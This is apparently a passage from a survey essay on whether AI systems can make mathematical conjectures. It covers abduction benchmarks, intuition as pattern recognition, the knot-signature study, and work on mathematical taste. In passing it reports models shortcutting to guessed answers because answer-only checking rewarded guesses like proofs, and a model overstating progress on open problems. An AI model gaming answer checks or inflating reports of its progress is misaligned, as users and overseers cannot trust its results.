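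If recombination instead means choosing among candidates of a type fixed in advance, then Galois did more than recombine, but it is no longer obvious that language models cannot do the same. They output text, which can express any definition a mathematician has published.

Gangloff claims that these systems could never produce some mathematics, however long they run. Taken literally, this is wrong. At each step a language model assigns a nonzero probability to every possible next piece of text, so it could produce any definition. That is little evidence of mathematical ability, because the same is true of a program that types random letters. But it makes Gangloff's claim one about how often a model produces a valuable new concept, and further training can change that.

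Historical cases show that new concepts have mattered and how a few people say they found them. They do not show how often new concepts matter, or that they cannot be found in other ways. The discoverers' accounts may also be unreliable, since Gangloff himself cites research in which people confidently gave the wrong causes for their own behaviour. A more informative test, suggested by DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis, would be to train a model only on texts from before a discovery and see whether it makes that discovery.

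Turing's case even counts against Gangloff, who thinks language models have read enough about mathematical practice, but that nothing leads them to single out a practice as worth formalising unless somebody points to it. Other people had pointed Turing to the practice he formalised. David Hilbert had asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given statement follows from the axioms, and Turing heard Max Newman lecture at Cambridge on whether a "mechanical" process could do this. Turing's version was the most convincing, but Alonzo Church and Emil Post formalised the same notion at about the same time.

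A reviewer of Zahavy's paper suggested that good prompting might already supply the missing step. Gangloff replies that a prompt can only combine what is already in the model's space of symbols, but this assumes the point in dispute. It would be better to examine how much of the new idea comes from the user. For example, a user who asks a model to formalise what a clerk does has already supplied Turing's idea, while one who asks only for a new concept that might help with a hard problem has contributed very little.

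As of August 2026, Gangloff knew of no case in which more search alone had produced a new basic concept. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis three months later is not a clear case either. Claude proposed steps that astonished Alpöge, but surprising steps can use familiar types of object, and Alpöge was guiding the work.

### What tests of abduction find

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) also tested abduction in language models directly, running eight models on 27 existing sets of problems, from medical diagnosis to short stories. In one set, models saw the beginning and end of a story and had to explain what happened in between. On average, they picked the right explanation from a list 84.5% of the time, but wrote an acceptable one themselves only 38.2% of the time. On a set of questions about cause and effect, the figures were 82.8% and 47.5%.

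The two scores are not really comparable, although they seem to support the view that models are bad at generation in particular. Random guessing between two options is right half the time, whereas another language model graded each written explanation by comparing it with a reference answer. A sensible explanation that differed from the reference could be marked wrong. Salimi and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people, who might also find writing an explanation harder than recognising one.

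The researchers found a more worrying weakness when evidence arrived in stages. Models had to name the group behind a series of cyberattacks and could change their answer after each new batch of evidence. The models named the same group every time in 78.5% of 400 trials, and moved from a wrong first answer to a right final one in only 7. A mathematician who held on to first guesses like this would be bad at forming conjectures. However, the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning or kept it to a minimum, and did not test the strongest models of late 2026.

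*Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, concluded that abduction in language models was still at an early stage. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which describes an experiment with 120 people on two-choice story problems, reports that people consistently did better than models in most previous studies. Such comparisons go out of date quickly. On one detective game with open-ended questions, models rose from the bottom quarter of human players to about the top 5% within nine months in 2025.

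Some tests use logic instead of stories. In an abductive syllogism, a model might read that all whales are mammals and that Moby is a mammal, and have to propose a hypothesis that would explain why Moby is a mammal. The answer is that Moby is a whale, which would explain the fact but does not follow from the premises. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models generally did worse on such problems than on deduction.

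Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, used a task closer to mathematics. They gave models a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a minimal language for describing computation), and a second version whose rules they might have altered. The models often noticed a change but struggled to identify which rules were different. When several changes interacted, the models frequently found only some of them.

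The most favourable result concerns one part of Zahavy's jump, the ability to give up a natural answer when the facts exclude it. Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) designed puzzles to test this in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*. In the simplest, a hidden set contains one known element, and an operation rearranges the set but leaves that element in place. Doing the operation twice restores the original order. The natural answer is that the set has no other elements and the operation does nothing. Shi and colleagues then add that the operation must move something and that the set has at most three elements. The only solution is then that the set has two more elements, which the operation swaps.

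Three models, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the extra conditions. With the conditions, they found the correct new answer in 159 of 162 trials. Two smaller models that anyone can download, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, were right about 97% of the time on the same family of puzzles, but nearly all the answers from Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B broke one of the rules. The successes show that a language model can depart from its default answer. They do not refute Gangloff, because Shi and colleagues supplied both the conditions and the form of the answer, and a simple search program could solve the same puzzles.

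None of these tests involves making a mathematical conjecture. The testers choose what needs explaining and know the answer in advance, and the explanation usually covers a single event or a small system. A conjecture often covers infinitely many cases, and the mathematician has to choose its subject. Frey was also describing a curve that he hoped did not exist, rather than explaining something he had observed.

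## The view that intuition is learned pattern recognition

Expert intuition may consist of recognising patterns learned from experience. If so, intuition should be easier for neural networks than most other parts of mathematics. The separation claim would then be backwards, because machines would acquire mathematical intuition before the ability to prove things. Zahavy and Gangloff both accept that language models are good at finding patterns, but they look for the human advantage elsewhere.

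### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found AI research, came to this view by studying chess. In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot had found that grandmasters quickly saw the most promising moves, while mediocre players often did not consider the best ones. Simon and William Chase estimated in 1973 that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces at a glance, and that learning them takes about a decade of serious play. Recognising a pattern brings a good move to mind. Simon later applied the idea to all expert intuition, which he called "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

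On this account, it is unsurprising that experts often can't explain their hunches. A small child can tell a dog from a cat without being able to say how. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses who could tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. Researchers questioned them closely about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

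Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein, who admired the intuition of experts such as fire commanders, expected to disagree but settled on the same two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had a good opportunity to learn them through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Fire commanders usually meet both conditions, but political experts who make long-term forecasts do not, and Philip Tetlock found that they did no better than people who simply read newspapers. Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century doctor often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. His hunches kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and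 so infected them.

A strong feeling of certainty is no substitute for these conditions, because wrong intuitions can feel just as convincing as right ones.

Mathematics meets the first condition very well, since a theorem never stops being true. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review of professions in which James Shanteau counted mathematicians among those who develop real expertise. Feedback is less consistent. A mathematician can sometimes refute a guess in a minute by calculating an example, but Riemann never learned whether his hypothesis was true.

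Developers train neural networks with an enormous amount of practice and immediate feedback, so Simon's account suggests that they should acquire intuitions too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus disagreed with Simon, because he thought experts take in a situation as a whole and no list of stored patterns could reproduce this. That was a serious objection to the AI programs of his time, which followed explicit rules. It has much less force against neural networks, which don't contain such a list.

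### Predicting the signature of a knot

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016, partly by learning to judge moves that people judge by intuition. Davies, Veličković and colleagues tried to bring the same kind of learning to research mathematics in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021). Their team included DeepMind researchers and the mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby of Oxford and Geordie Williamson of Sydney.

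One of their two projects was about knots. A mathematical knot is a closed loop, like a tangled piece of string with its ends glued together. Mathematicians distinguish knots by their invariants, quantities that stay the same however you pull the loop without cutting it. One invariant is the signature, a whole number calculated from a drawing of the knot. Other invariants are geometric. For most knots, the space around the loop has a natural hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. The volume of this space is an invariant, as are many of its other measurements.

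The signature and the hyperbolic measurements come from different branches of mathematics, and the team suspected an undiscovered connection. They used existing software to calculate both for about 1.7 million knots that can be drawn with at most 16 crossings, and for about a million random knots drawn with 80 crossings. Then they trained a small neural network to predict a knot's signature from its hyperbolic measurements. On knots outside the training data, the network was right 78% of the time, compared with a baseline of 25%, and never wrong by more than 2, so there had to be some connection.

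The network's success did not reveal what the connection was. To find out, the researchers used attribution, a way of estimating which inputs matter most to a network's predictions. They calculated

rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

where xᵢ is one of the measurements and L is a number that is larger when the prediction is worse. If a tiny change in a measurement would greatly change L, then rᵢ is large and the measurement probably matters. Three numbers stood out. A second network that received only these three predicted the signature as well as the first.

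All three numbers describe a thin tube around the knot. In hyperbolic geometry the tube's surface is flat, meaning you could cut it open and lay it out as a parallelogram without stretching it. The complex number μ gives the distance and direction you travel if you go once around the tube the short way, and λ gives the same for a trip along the whole length of the knot. By the usual convention λ is real, so the three numbers are λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ.

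The mathematicians thought about what these numbers mean and combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope(K) = the real part of λ/μ

A person who starts on the short loop around the tube and walks away from it at a right angle will eventually meet it again. They will have gone once along the knot, minus some number of turns around the tube. That number, which need not be whole, is the natural slope. When the researchers plotted the slope against the signature, the points lay close to a straight line, with the signature about half the slope. A straight-line formula using only the slope was right 78% of the time, as often as the original network.

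They then conjectured that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

where σ is the signature and vol is the volume. In other words, twice the signature can differ from the slope only by an amount that the volume controls. Several large sets of knots supported this conjecture, but it is false. The team built about 36,000 special knots to test it, by repeatedly twisting four to six strands around each other and joining the ends, and found counterexamples among them. Extra twists can keep increasing the left-hand side while the volume stays below a fixed limit.

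Their corrected version brings in the injectivity radius, inj(K), which is small when the space around the knot contains very short closed loops. Heavy twisting creates such loops. It was also one of the next most important measurements according to the attribution step. The new statement is that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³

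When inj(K) is small, the right-hand side is large, so the bound allows for the knots that violated the first version. The mathematicians proved this version in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021). The data show that c must be at least 0.23392, and the team thought it reasonable to conjecture that 0.3 is enough.

Davies and colleagues were surprised that mathematicians had overlooked such a simple connection in a well-studied subject. Kahneman and Klein thought people normally find simple, reliable cues if they get enough experience and feedback. Apparently nobody had compared these particular quantities across a large number of knots, so mathematicians may have missed the connection because they lacked the experience that the network got from millions of examples.

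### How much the network contributed

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the publicity had wildly exaggerated the machine's part. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), he divided the knot project into eleven steps and found that machine learning mattered in only two, which were establishing that the measurements predict the signature and narrowing them down to three. People chose the question and about a dozen promising measurements. They also defined the slope, stated both conjectures, realised which knots might refute the first and proved the second. The software that calculated the invariants was probably more sophisticated than the network.

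Davis also thought that conventional statistics would probably have been enough, since there were only twelve measurements and the connection was fairly simple. This is a good reason not to be impressed by the particular network, but it barely weakens Simon's view, because a simpler statistical method would also have learned a pattern from examples.

Davis was more impressed by the team's other project, which Williamson worked on. It concerned a forty-year-old conjecture that a certain polynomial can be calculated from a certain network of points and arrows. Some of these networks have 362,880 points, so it is hard to develop a feeling for them. Attribution showed that arrows of one special kind mattered unusually often, although the researchers had not told the program which arrows those were. Davis accepted that this gave the mathematicians information they had not anticipated. Using this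 information, they found a way to split each network into two parts, proved that some such split always gives the right polynomial, and conjectured that every such split does. They checked the new conjecture on about three million cases. If it is true, it would settle the older one.

Davis warned that AI had a history of successes that nobody could repeat on a second problem. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that other mathematicians have since used the approach on affine Deligne–Lusztig varieties, a family of geometric objects. A system called PatternMiner automates part of the approach. So the approach was not limited to one problem, though it still needs problems for which a computer can generate plenty of examples.

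His last objection was to the word "intuition". He thought that an intuitive grasp of a concept connects it to something familiar, such as space or motion, and that no teacher would try to give students one by reporting that a pattern holds in a certain percentage of examples. This is a fair description of intuitive *understanding*, but intuition can also mean a spontaneous judgement, as it did for Turing, and the network's predictions partly resemble such judgements. Like the nurses, the network could use cues that nobody had yet put into words, and the researchers had to investigate it to find out what those cues were.

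A more important difference is that the network made predictions about one knot at a time and never produced a statement about all knots, which a conjecture requires. Davies and colleagues wrote that they had used machine learning to guide expert mathematicians rather than to generate conjectures directly. *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) similarly argued that such networks help most with the intuitive parts of mathematics, such as spotting patterns, deciding where a counterexample might be and choosing what to calculate next.

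### Networks with intuition but without reasoning

Psychologists often divide thinking into "system 1", which is fast and automatic, and "system 2", which is slow and deliberate. You use system 1 to recognise a friend's face and system 2 to multiply 17 by 24. In *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, Bengio and Whitammer (2024) argued that neural networks were already fairly good at system 1 but weaker at system 2. (The journal version names the second author as Nikolay Malkin.) If they were right, AI's main weakness was careful reasoning rather than intuition.

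On this view, guessing whether a statement is true is an ordinary learning problem. A language model learns from a sample of human writing to estimate whether a person could have written a new paragraph. Similarly, a network could learn from a sample of proved statements to estimate whether a new statement is provable before anyone has proved it. Researchers could measure this skill by hiding part of Lean's library, Mathlib, and asking for predictions about the hidden statements.

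A mathematician also needs to know which statements to consider. Bengio and Whitammer proposed that a good collection of theorems is like a compressed computer file, because it is short but lets you derive many other statements in a few steps. For example, the theorem that the first n odd numbers add up to n² replaces an endless list of separate sums. A clumsier version of the same theorem would make the collection longer without making anything easier to prove, so it would not be worth adding.

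Before there is a proof, one can estimate how much a learner would gain from settling a statement. If the learner gives it a probability p of being true, the expected gain in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50% and about 0.08 bits when p is 99%, so the formula gives higher scores to statements the learner is unsure about. Bengio and Whitammer suggested training a network to propose conjectures with a probability proportional to a score of this general kind, so that it would produce varied conjectures instead of repeating the best one.

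The compression idea has trouble with some famous cases. Few other theorems follow from Fermat's Last Theorem, so it would probably score low. Its main benefit was the new mathematics people developed while trying to prove it, which Bengio and Whitammer mention but do not include in their measure. They also leave out practical applications. The Riemann hypothesis would score much higher, since mathematicians have derived many results from it without a proof.

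Their essay only partly contradicts the claim that guessing truths before proof separates human mathematicians from AI. They argue that neural networks have intuitive abilities in general, based on evidence from language and images. But they treat a machine that makes interesting mathematical conjectures as something researchers had yet to build, and they offer ideas for building it.

### Right answers without proofs in 2025

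The language models of 2024 and early 2025 often guessed correct answers that they couldn't prove, as we would expect if they had good intuition but reasoned badly.

Suppose that a test asks how many ways there are to cover a 2 × 20 strip with dominoes. A solver counts the ways for strips of length 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and gets 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. These are Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The solver continues the sequence and answers 10,946. That is correct and earns full marks, but the solver has only recognised a pattern. A proof would have to explain why it continues. (The strip ends either in one upright domino or in two flat ones, which leaves a strip shorter by 1 or by 2.)

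*OpenAI-o1 AB Testing* (2024) found similar behavior in OpenAI's o1-mini, which checked a few small numbers and guessed the answer but had trouble writing a rigorous proof. Guessing this way could produce high scores on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, because a computer marks only the final answers. In early 2025, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI's o3-mini solved 20% of the problems when it had eight tries at each, and 32% when it could also run programs. Yet the post reported no known case of the model solving a recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is for school students but requires proofs.

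Epoch AI asked professional mathematicians to read o3-mini's reasoning on FrontierMath problems. They found that the model was very well-read and often relied on hunches and informal arguments, answering without trying to prove them. *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* reports a similar remark by Epoch AI mathematician Elliot Glazer, that most of the models' solutions to the hard problems came from heuristic shortcuts rather than understanding.

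*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested whether leading models could write proofs. Expert graders marked the models' answers to the six problems of that year's US olympiad, soon after the problems came out. The best model got only about a quarter of the marks. One common mistake was to notice a pattern in small cases and assert without proof that it always held, which would have been good enough in a test that asked only for a number.

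These results fit the idea that networks learn intuition first, but they also have a more ordinary explanation. Developers were training models on problems with answers that a computer could check, so a model that guessed correctly got the same reward as one that had a proof. A student who took only multiple-choice tests might also become good at guessing and poor at writing proofs.

The weakness did not last. In July 2025, four months after the US olympiad test, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote proofs that reached the gold-medal standard at the international olympiad. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the interviewer said that the time models spent reasoning about mathematics had grown in a year from a tenth of a minute to about a hundred minutes. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*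 put the publicly available version of Google's model lower, at the bronze-medal level.

Systematic checking has also helped. Google's *AI co-mathematician* (2026) has several agents explore a problem in parallel and review each other's work. It solved many more of FrontierMath's hardest problems than the 19% solved by the model it was built on. Bengio and Whitammer would have predicted roughly this from adding deliberate reasoning to a good guesser. By November 2026, Claude and Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which shows that AI systems can help prove difficult results as well as guess them.

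*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) calls informal mathematical reasoning "vibe maths", and judges that AI systems are getting as good at it as people are and can check the result in Lean better than people can. If this is right, the 2024 picture of a machine with intuition but no reasoning is out of date, and AI now has both. But this is an informal judgement about how AI systems find proofs, and is weak evidence about whether they come up with good conjectures.

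### Answering a question and posing one

A critic can accept that mathematical intuition is learned pattern recognition and still hold that guessing answers is the wrong skill to compare. Guessing that an answer is 10,946 is very different from proposing the Riemann hypothesis. Every problem on FrontierMath came from a person who thought it was worth asking, and Scientific American reported in 2025 that mathematicians might soon spend their time posing questions and leave much of the solving to AI.

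A good reply to part of this is that the solver who noticed the Fibonacci numbers had to guess that the pattern holds for strips of every length, or at least up to 20. The general version is a conjecture that the solver generated without being asked for one. The intermediate statements in a long proof are also unrequested conjectures, so a system that finds long proofs must be good at guessing statements that are true and useful for its goal.

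Riemann's own guess was more like this than it may seem. His formula for counting primes gave him an obvious reason to ask where the zeros were, and he guessed that they are all on the line. The solver of a test problem never has to find the question. The designers of the knot experiment found it for their network when they decided that a link between the signature and hyperbolic geometry would be worth having, which gave the network something to predict.

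Simon's account also seems to leave no room for originality, because nobody can recognise what they have never seen. Kahneman and Klein answer that creative intuitions also come from patterns in memory, but ones that few people find. They mention a test that asks for a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people quickly think of "sky", but everyone can see that it is right. Frey's insight about Fermat's Last Theorem was rather like this, because it joined known ingredients. Galois's invention of groups is harder to explain this way. A word puzzle is also weak evidence about either of them, since its designer knows that an answer exists.

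### Learning from slow feedback

The other main objection comes from Kahneman and Klein's second condition. A chess player finds out within hours whether a move was good, but some conjectures stay open for longer than a human lifetime, and neither a person nor a network can learn from the answer until it is known.

However, one can practise on questions that already have answers. A student can guess whether a textbook theorem is true before reading the proof, and a network could do the same with millions of statements. Well-chosen questions also provide more information per answer. Bengio and Whitammer give the example of finding an unknown threshold between 1 and N by asking whether particular numbers are above it. If N is a million, always asking about the middle of the remaining range takes about 20 questions, while asking about random numbers would take something like a million to find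 the threshold exactly. A system that can choose its own examples and check them by computer may therefore need much less experience than one that learns from whatever examples it happens to encounter.

It is less clear that the skill would carry over to the hardest open problems. Kahneman and Klein describe professionals who get good feedback on short-term judgements and then become overconfident about long-term ones, where they have little skill. A guesser trained on settled statements could fail in the same way, because those statements are probably not typical of the ones that remain open.

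But human mathematicians learned from settled statements too. If slow feedback makes a network's guess about a famous open problem untrustworthy, it is also a reason to be careful with an expert's guess. Slow feedback gives people no advantage, and machines can get far more practice on questions that have quick answers. Neither people nor machines can get quick feedback on whether a conjecture was worth making. A proof assistant can confirm that a theorem is true, but mathematicians may take decades to find out whether it matters.

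## The view that the human part is choosing what to conjecture

Someone could accept that machines generate conjectures, and even judge well which ones are true, and still think people have to choose the ones that matter.

This view has two versions. In the first, choosing what to conjecture is a skill that people have and machines so far lack. In the second, the choice belongs to people because mathematics exists for people, however skilled machines become. Evidence about what machines can do is relevant only to the first version.

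### Taste

In *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, a comment published in Nature in June, Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing what to conjecture takes a skill AI systems lack. Four of the five authors work at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences and one at Google DeepMind. They call this skill "taste", a sense of where a question comes from, why it is timely and how it fits into its field. They write that most conjectures AI generates are trivial, already known or false, and that human experts still decide which ones to pursue.

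It is easy to produce bad conjectures about prime numbers, whether trivial, already known or false. "The product of two primes is never prime" is trivial. Goldbach's conjecture has been known for centuries. "If p is prime, then 2ᵖ − 1 is prime" is true for 2, 3, 5 and 7 but false for 11, because 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 = 23 × 89.

Burtsev and colleagues don't say how many conjectures they counted or how human conjectures compare. Most human conjectures may be bad too, since mathematicians drop most of their trivial, already known or false ideas without telling anyone.

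They attribute the lack of taste to current systems' limited access to the wider context of a question. That sounds fixable, and they suggest that a system could start by mapping existing mathematics to find gaps and unexpected parallels, and then make conjectures to bridge them.

### A nose for progress

The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers described a related weakness in August 2026, just after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) called the solutions extraordinarily impressive but wondered why there weren't many more, given how much faster than people language models work.

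He guessed that the models know a huge amount of mathematics and try a great many ideas, including ones a person would think unlikely to work, until they get lucky. People can't try that many ideas, so they depend on what Gowers calls a "nose" for whether they are making progress, and use it to abandon bad directions early.

Suppose every step of a problem offers ten options, and a person's intuition safely rules out eight of them. If the solution is six steps deep, there are a million paths, but the person has to try only 64. A machine that has no intuition but works a million times faster still wins easily, because it can try all million paths in the time the person needs for one. If the solution is twelve steps deep, the person has 4,096 paths to try and the machine has a trillion, which take it as long as a million paths would take the person, so the person wins. Speed can therefore make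 up for poor intuition only when the solution is not too many steps deep.

Gowers's evidence was informal. Experts who studied the AI solutions often said that they were amazed at first, and then realised that a suitable specialist could have found the approach with a small hint. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often suggested approaches that seemed much less promising once he had thought about them. It would also report that it had reduced the problem to a narrower question. These reports excited him at first, but not after this had happened five times without obvious progress.

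These reductions are a kind of conjecture because each one involves guessing that some intermediate statement is true, would solve the problem and is easier to prove. A weak nose for reductions is therefore poor judgment about which statements to conjecture.

Gowers was unsure whether further training would fix this. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models trained on them get few examples of bad directions. A model with enough compute to search widely also gains little from ruling out bad directions early. But he pointed out that human mathematicians don't see each other's dead ends either, and learn largely by doing. Developers now train models in a similar way, on the models' own attempts at problems. Gowers suggested penalising a model during training for exploring too many dead ends, and he thought models would probably soon develop a sense of which directions are promising.

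*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026) gives some support to both his criticism and his optimism. It tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. The model greatly overestimated its ability to settle them, but its confidence was still useful for ranking them. Pruning requires only a ranking, because you only need to know which direction to try first. However, a conjecture that a model can settle may not be one that anybody cares about.

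### Do people and models find the same problems interesting?

*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine ratings of how interesting and how difficult mathematical problems are. The 18 problems came mostly from American school competitions or were altered versions of competition problems. The study recruited 63 people online who had studied some mathematics at college. Each person thought about ten of the problems for at least a minute apiece, then rated them from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. Twelve language models rated the same 18 problems, usually 20 times each.

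The researchers averaged the ratings for each problem and measured agreement with R², which is 1 if a straight line perfectly predicts one set of averages from the other and 0 if it doesn't help at all. Agreement between models and people ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78, while two random halves of the people agreed at 0.72. So the best models predicted the average human rating about as well as other people did.

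The models were worse at reproducing how much people disagree. To measure this, Mishra and colleagues calculated how many points ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one group's spread of ratings into another's. The distance was 9.5 points between two halves of the human group, and 12.4 to 21.9 points between people and a single model. Pooling the ratings of four models reduced the distance from people to 9.1 points.

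Reasoning models also seemed to treat "interesting" as nearly the same as "difficult". Their ratings for the two had an R² of about 0.9 or more, compared with an average of 0.47 for individual people. Difficulty would be a bad basis for choosing conjectures, because it is easy to invent very hard questions that nobody wants answered, such as whether the digits of π ever contain a million sevens in a row.

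Mistral 7B, a small model, came closest to the human raters in its spread of ratings. GPT-5 and o3 are much better at mathematics, but their ratings were among the furthest from the human ones. Agreement with these raters is therefore a poor measure of mathematical taste. The raters were not research mathematicians, who might have agreed more with the stronger models.

The researchers also asked 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad what makes a problem interesting, such as a simple and elegant statement. The competitors disagreed widely about how important each factor was, while most models gave nearly the same answer every time.

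In a small final experiment, three models wrote 90 competition problems, and the researchers removed the invalid ones. Thirty new raters, who did not know that AI had written the problems, found them fairly interesting, with average scores of about 59 to 63 out of 100 and no significant difference between the models. But the models were bad at picking out the most interesting ones. Even the model that agreed most with people on these problems had a correlation of only 0.34 with their ratings, which could easily have been chance.

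### Predicting which theorems mathematicians value

Competition problems are far from research. Gangloff, who bet in August that current systems only recombine, published a study in November that comes closer, *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026). It uses choices that mathematicians had already made. Contributors to Mathlib, the Lean library, often list a file's main results at the top, and they had listed 3,205 theorems this way. The test was to pick out the listed theorem from a pair in the same branch of mathematics, one listed and one unlisted. Random guessing would be right half the time.

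Given only the theorems' statements, Qwen2.5-32B, a language model from 2024, ranked the listed theorem higher in 76% of pairs. A formula that combined measurements of the statement, the proof and the earlier results the proof used was right in 78% of pairs, and the model and formula together were right in 81%. On theorems from curated lists such as "100 theorems", the figures were 81% for the model, 83% for the formula and 87% for both.

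The language model's score is the most relevant one for conjectures, because a conjecture has no proof to measure. The score is respectable for an old and fairly small model with no special training for the task. Memory probably doesn't explain such results, because in another test, where the model had to identify which theorems appeared in a paper's introduction, it did slightly better on papers posted after its release than on older ones.

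Gangloff also found that mathematicians' preferences are mostly shared, which gives a machine more to learn than purely personal taste would. With a single set of weights for its measurements, the formula kept between 91% and 99% of its predictive power across three groups of people who single out theorems. Branches of mathematics did not seem to have their own tastes, although individual authors did to a small extent.

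The results were much worse for fine distinctions. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions. Qwen2.5-32B picked the original from its group 45% of the time, compared with 26% for random guessing. The formula scored 62%, but mainly because it used the text leading up to the theorem, which the theorem's author wrote knowing what came next. Fine distinctions matter for conjectures because much of the work is choosing the exact statement. For example, Riemann could have made the weaker conjecture that *most* of the zeros lie on the line.

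The language model did poorly on definitions too, ranking the main ones above others in only 55% of pairs, barely better than chance. Gangloff found that how often later work used a definition was a better guide, but that information doesn't exist when a definition is new. The model's poor result fits his earlier view that AI systems are weakest with new concepts, though people may also be bad at predicting which definitions will be useful.

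Someone had already found each of these theorems interesting enough to add to Mathlib. So the study tests whether a machine can pick out the best results from a set of good ones, which may be easier than finding one good conjecture among many bad ones.

### Training programs to score interestingness

Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, tried the harder task of searching for interesting mathematics among mostly worthless material. Their system starts with a few basic ideas, such as addition and multiplication, and combines them by fixed rules into new definitions and conjectures. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, so a short program scores each new definition for interestingness. The system then mostly develops the definitions with high scores.

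A language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote many versions of the scoring program. The researchers' software tested each version by counting how many of 180 items from an introductory number theory textbook the system found in a minute. The language model then wrote new versions based on the most successful ones.

Starting from basic arithmetic, the system found an average of 4.4 textbook items when it chose its steps at random. The best of the older, hand-written measures, which favours ideas that take few steps to build, raised the average to 8.6. The best programs from the new method averaged 24.0, or 22.4 when the method ran without its most novel component, which saves useful pieces of code for reuse. The system rediscovered powers and prime numbers but had difficulty finding the textbook's conjectures.

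Even a weak language model could therefore help produce something that works like taste, at least for elementary mathematics. But the researchers rewarded the system for finding what was already in a textbook. A high score shows that a program can learn which known ideas people value, but doesn't show that it can recognise a valuable idea nobody has had yet.

### Deciding what mathematics is for

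Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, would still say that the choice of what to conjecture belongs to people even if a machine matched the best mathematicians on every test of taste. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, a post of 4 December on Scott Aaronson's blog, Braverman (2026) writes that AI can help people explore and evaluate questions, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*".

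Braverman isn't claiming that machines will perform badly, so no performance by a machine could refute his claim. A machine could predict perfectly which conjectures mathematicians will care about, but its predictions would be correct only because they matched what mathematicians do care about. Similarly, a friend who knows you well might predict what you will order in a restaurant, and might even suggest something you like better than your usual choice, without deciding what you like.

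Braverman thinks mathematical importance is a value that people assign, since most theorems have no direct practical use. If somebody found a way to make gold cheaply, appraisers would lower its price, and nobody would accuse the appraisers of cheating. He thinks mathematicians are equally entitled to value proofs differently once machines can produce them easily.

Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, also separates what machines can do from what mathematicians want. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) asks readers to assume that AI will soon be able to do a reasonable share of research mathematics. Mathematicians have several goals, such as solving problems, developing theories and training students. In the past, progress on one usually brought progress on the others, so the number of solved problems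 was a fair measure of success. Tao expects this to change if people use AI only to increase that number.

Tao describes a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance. After somebody finds a proof, people need to check it, explain it clearly, absorb it into their own work and finally give it a place in the standard theory that students learn. If AI speeds up only the finding of proofs, they will pile up at every later stage. He suggests that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, even if a computer has verified the proof. Conjectures could pile up in the same way, and a conjecture can't guide research if nobody has time to read it.

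Tao does make some claims about ability. He thinks AI is least able to speed up the stage of working results into the standard theory. An AI system that wrote excellent textbooks would count against this claim, but not against his view that mathematics should help people understand. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), the declaration he signed in September with 24 other Fields medallists, also addresses both ability and purpose. It accepts that language models can solve major open problems, but objects that AI companies are pursuing different aims from mathematicians.

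In *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines* (2025), Akshay Venkatesh expects automation to change what mathematics is, and thinks mathematicians will have to renegotiate this among themselves and with society. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), he also emphasises the social processes by which a field decides what is significant. A machine's suggestions could influence such a process, but people would still have to decide how much weight to give them.

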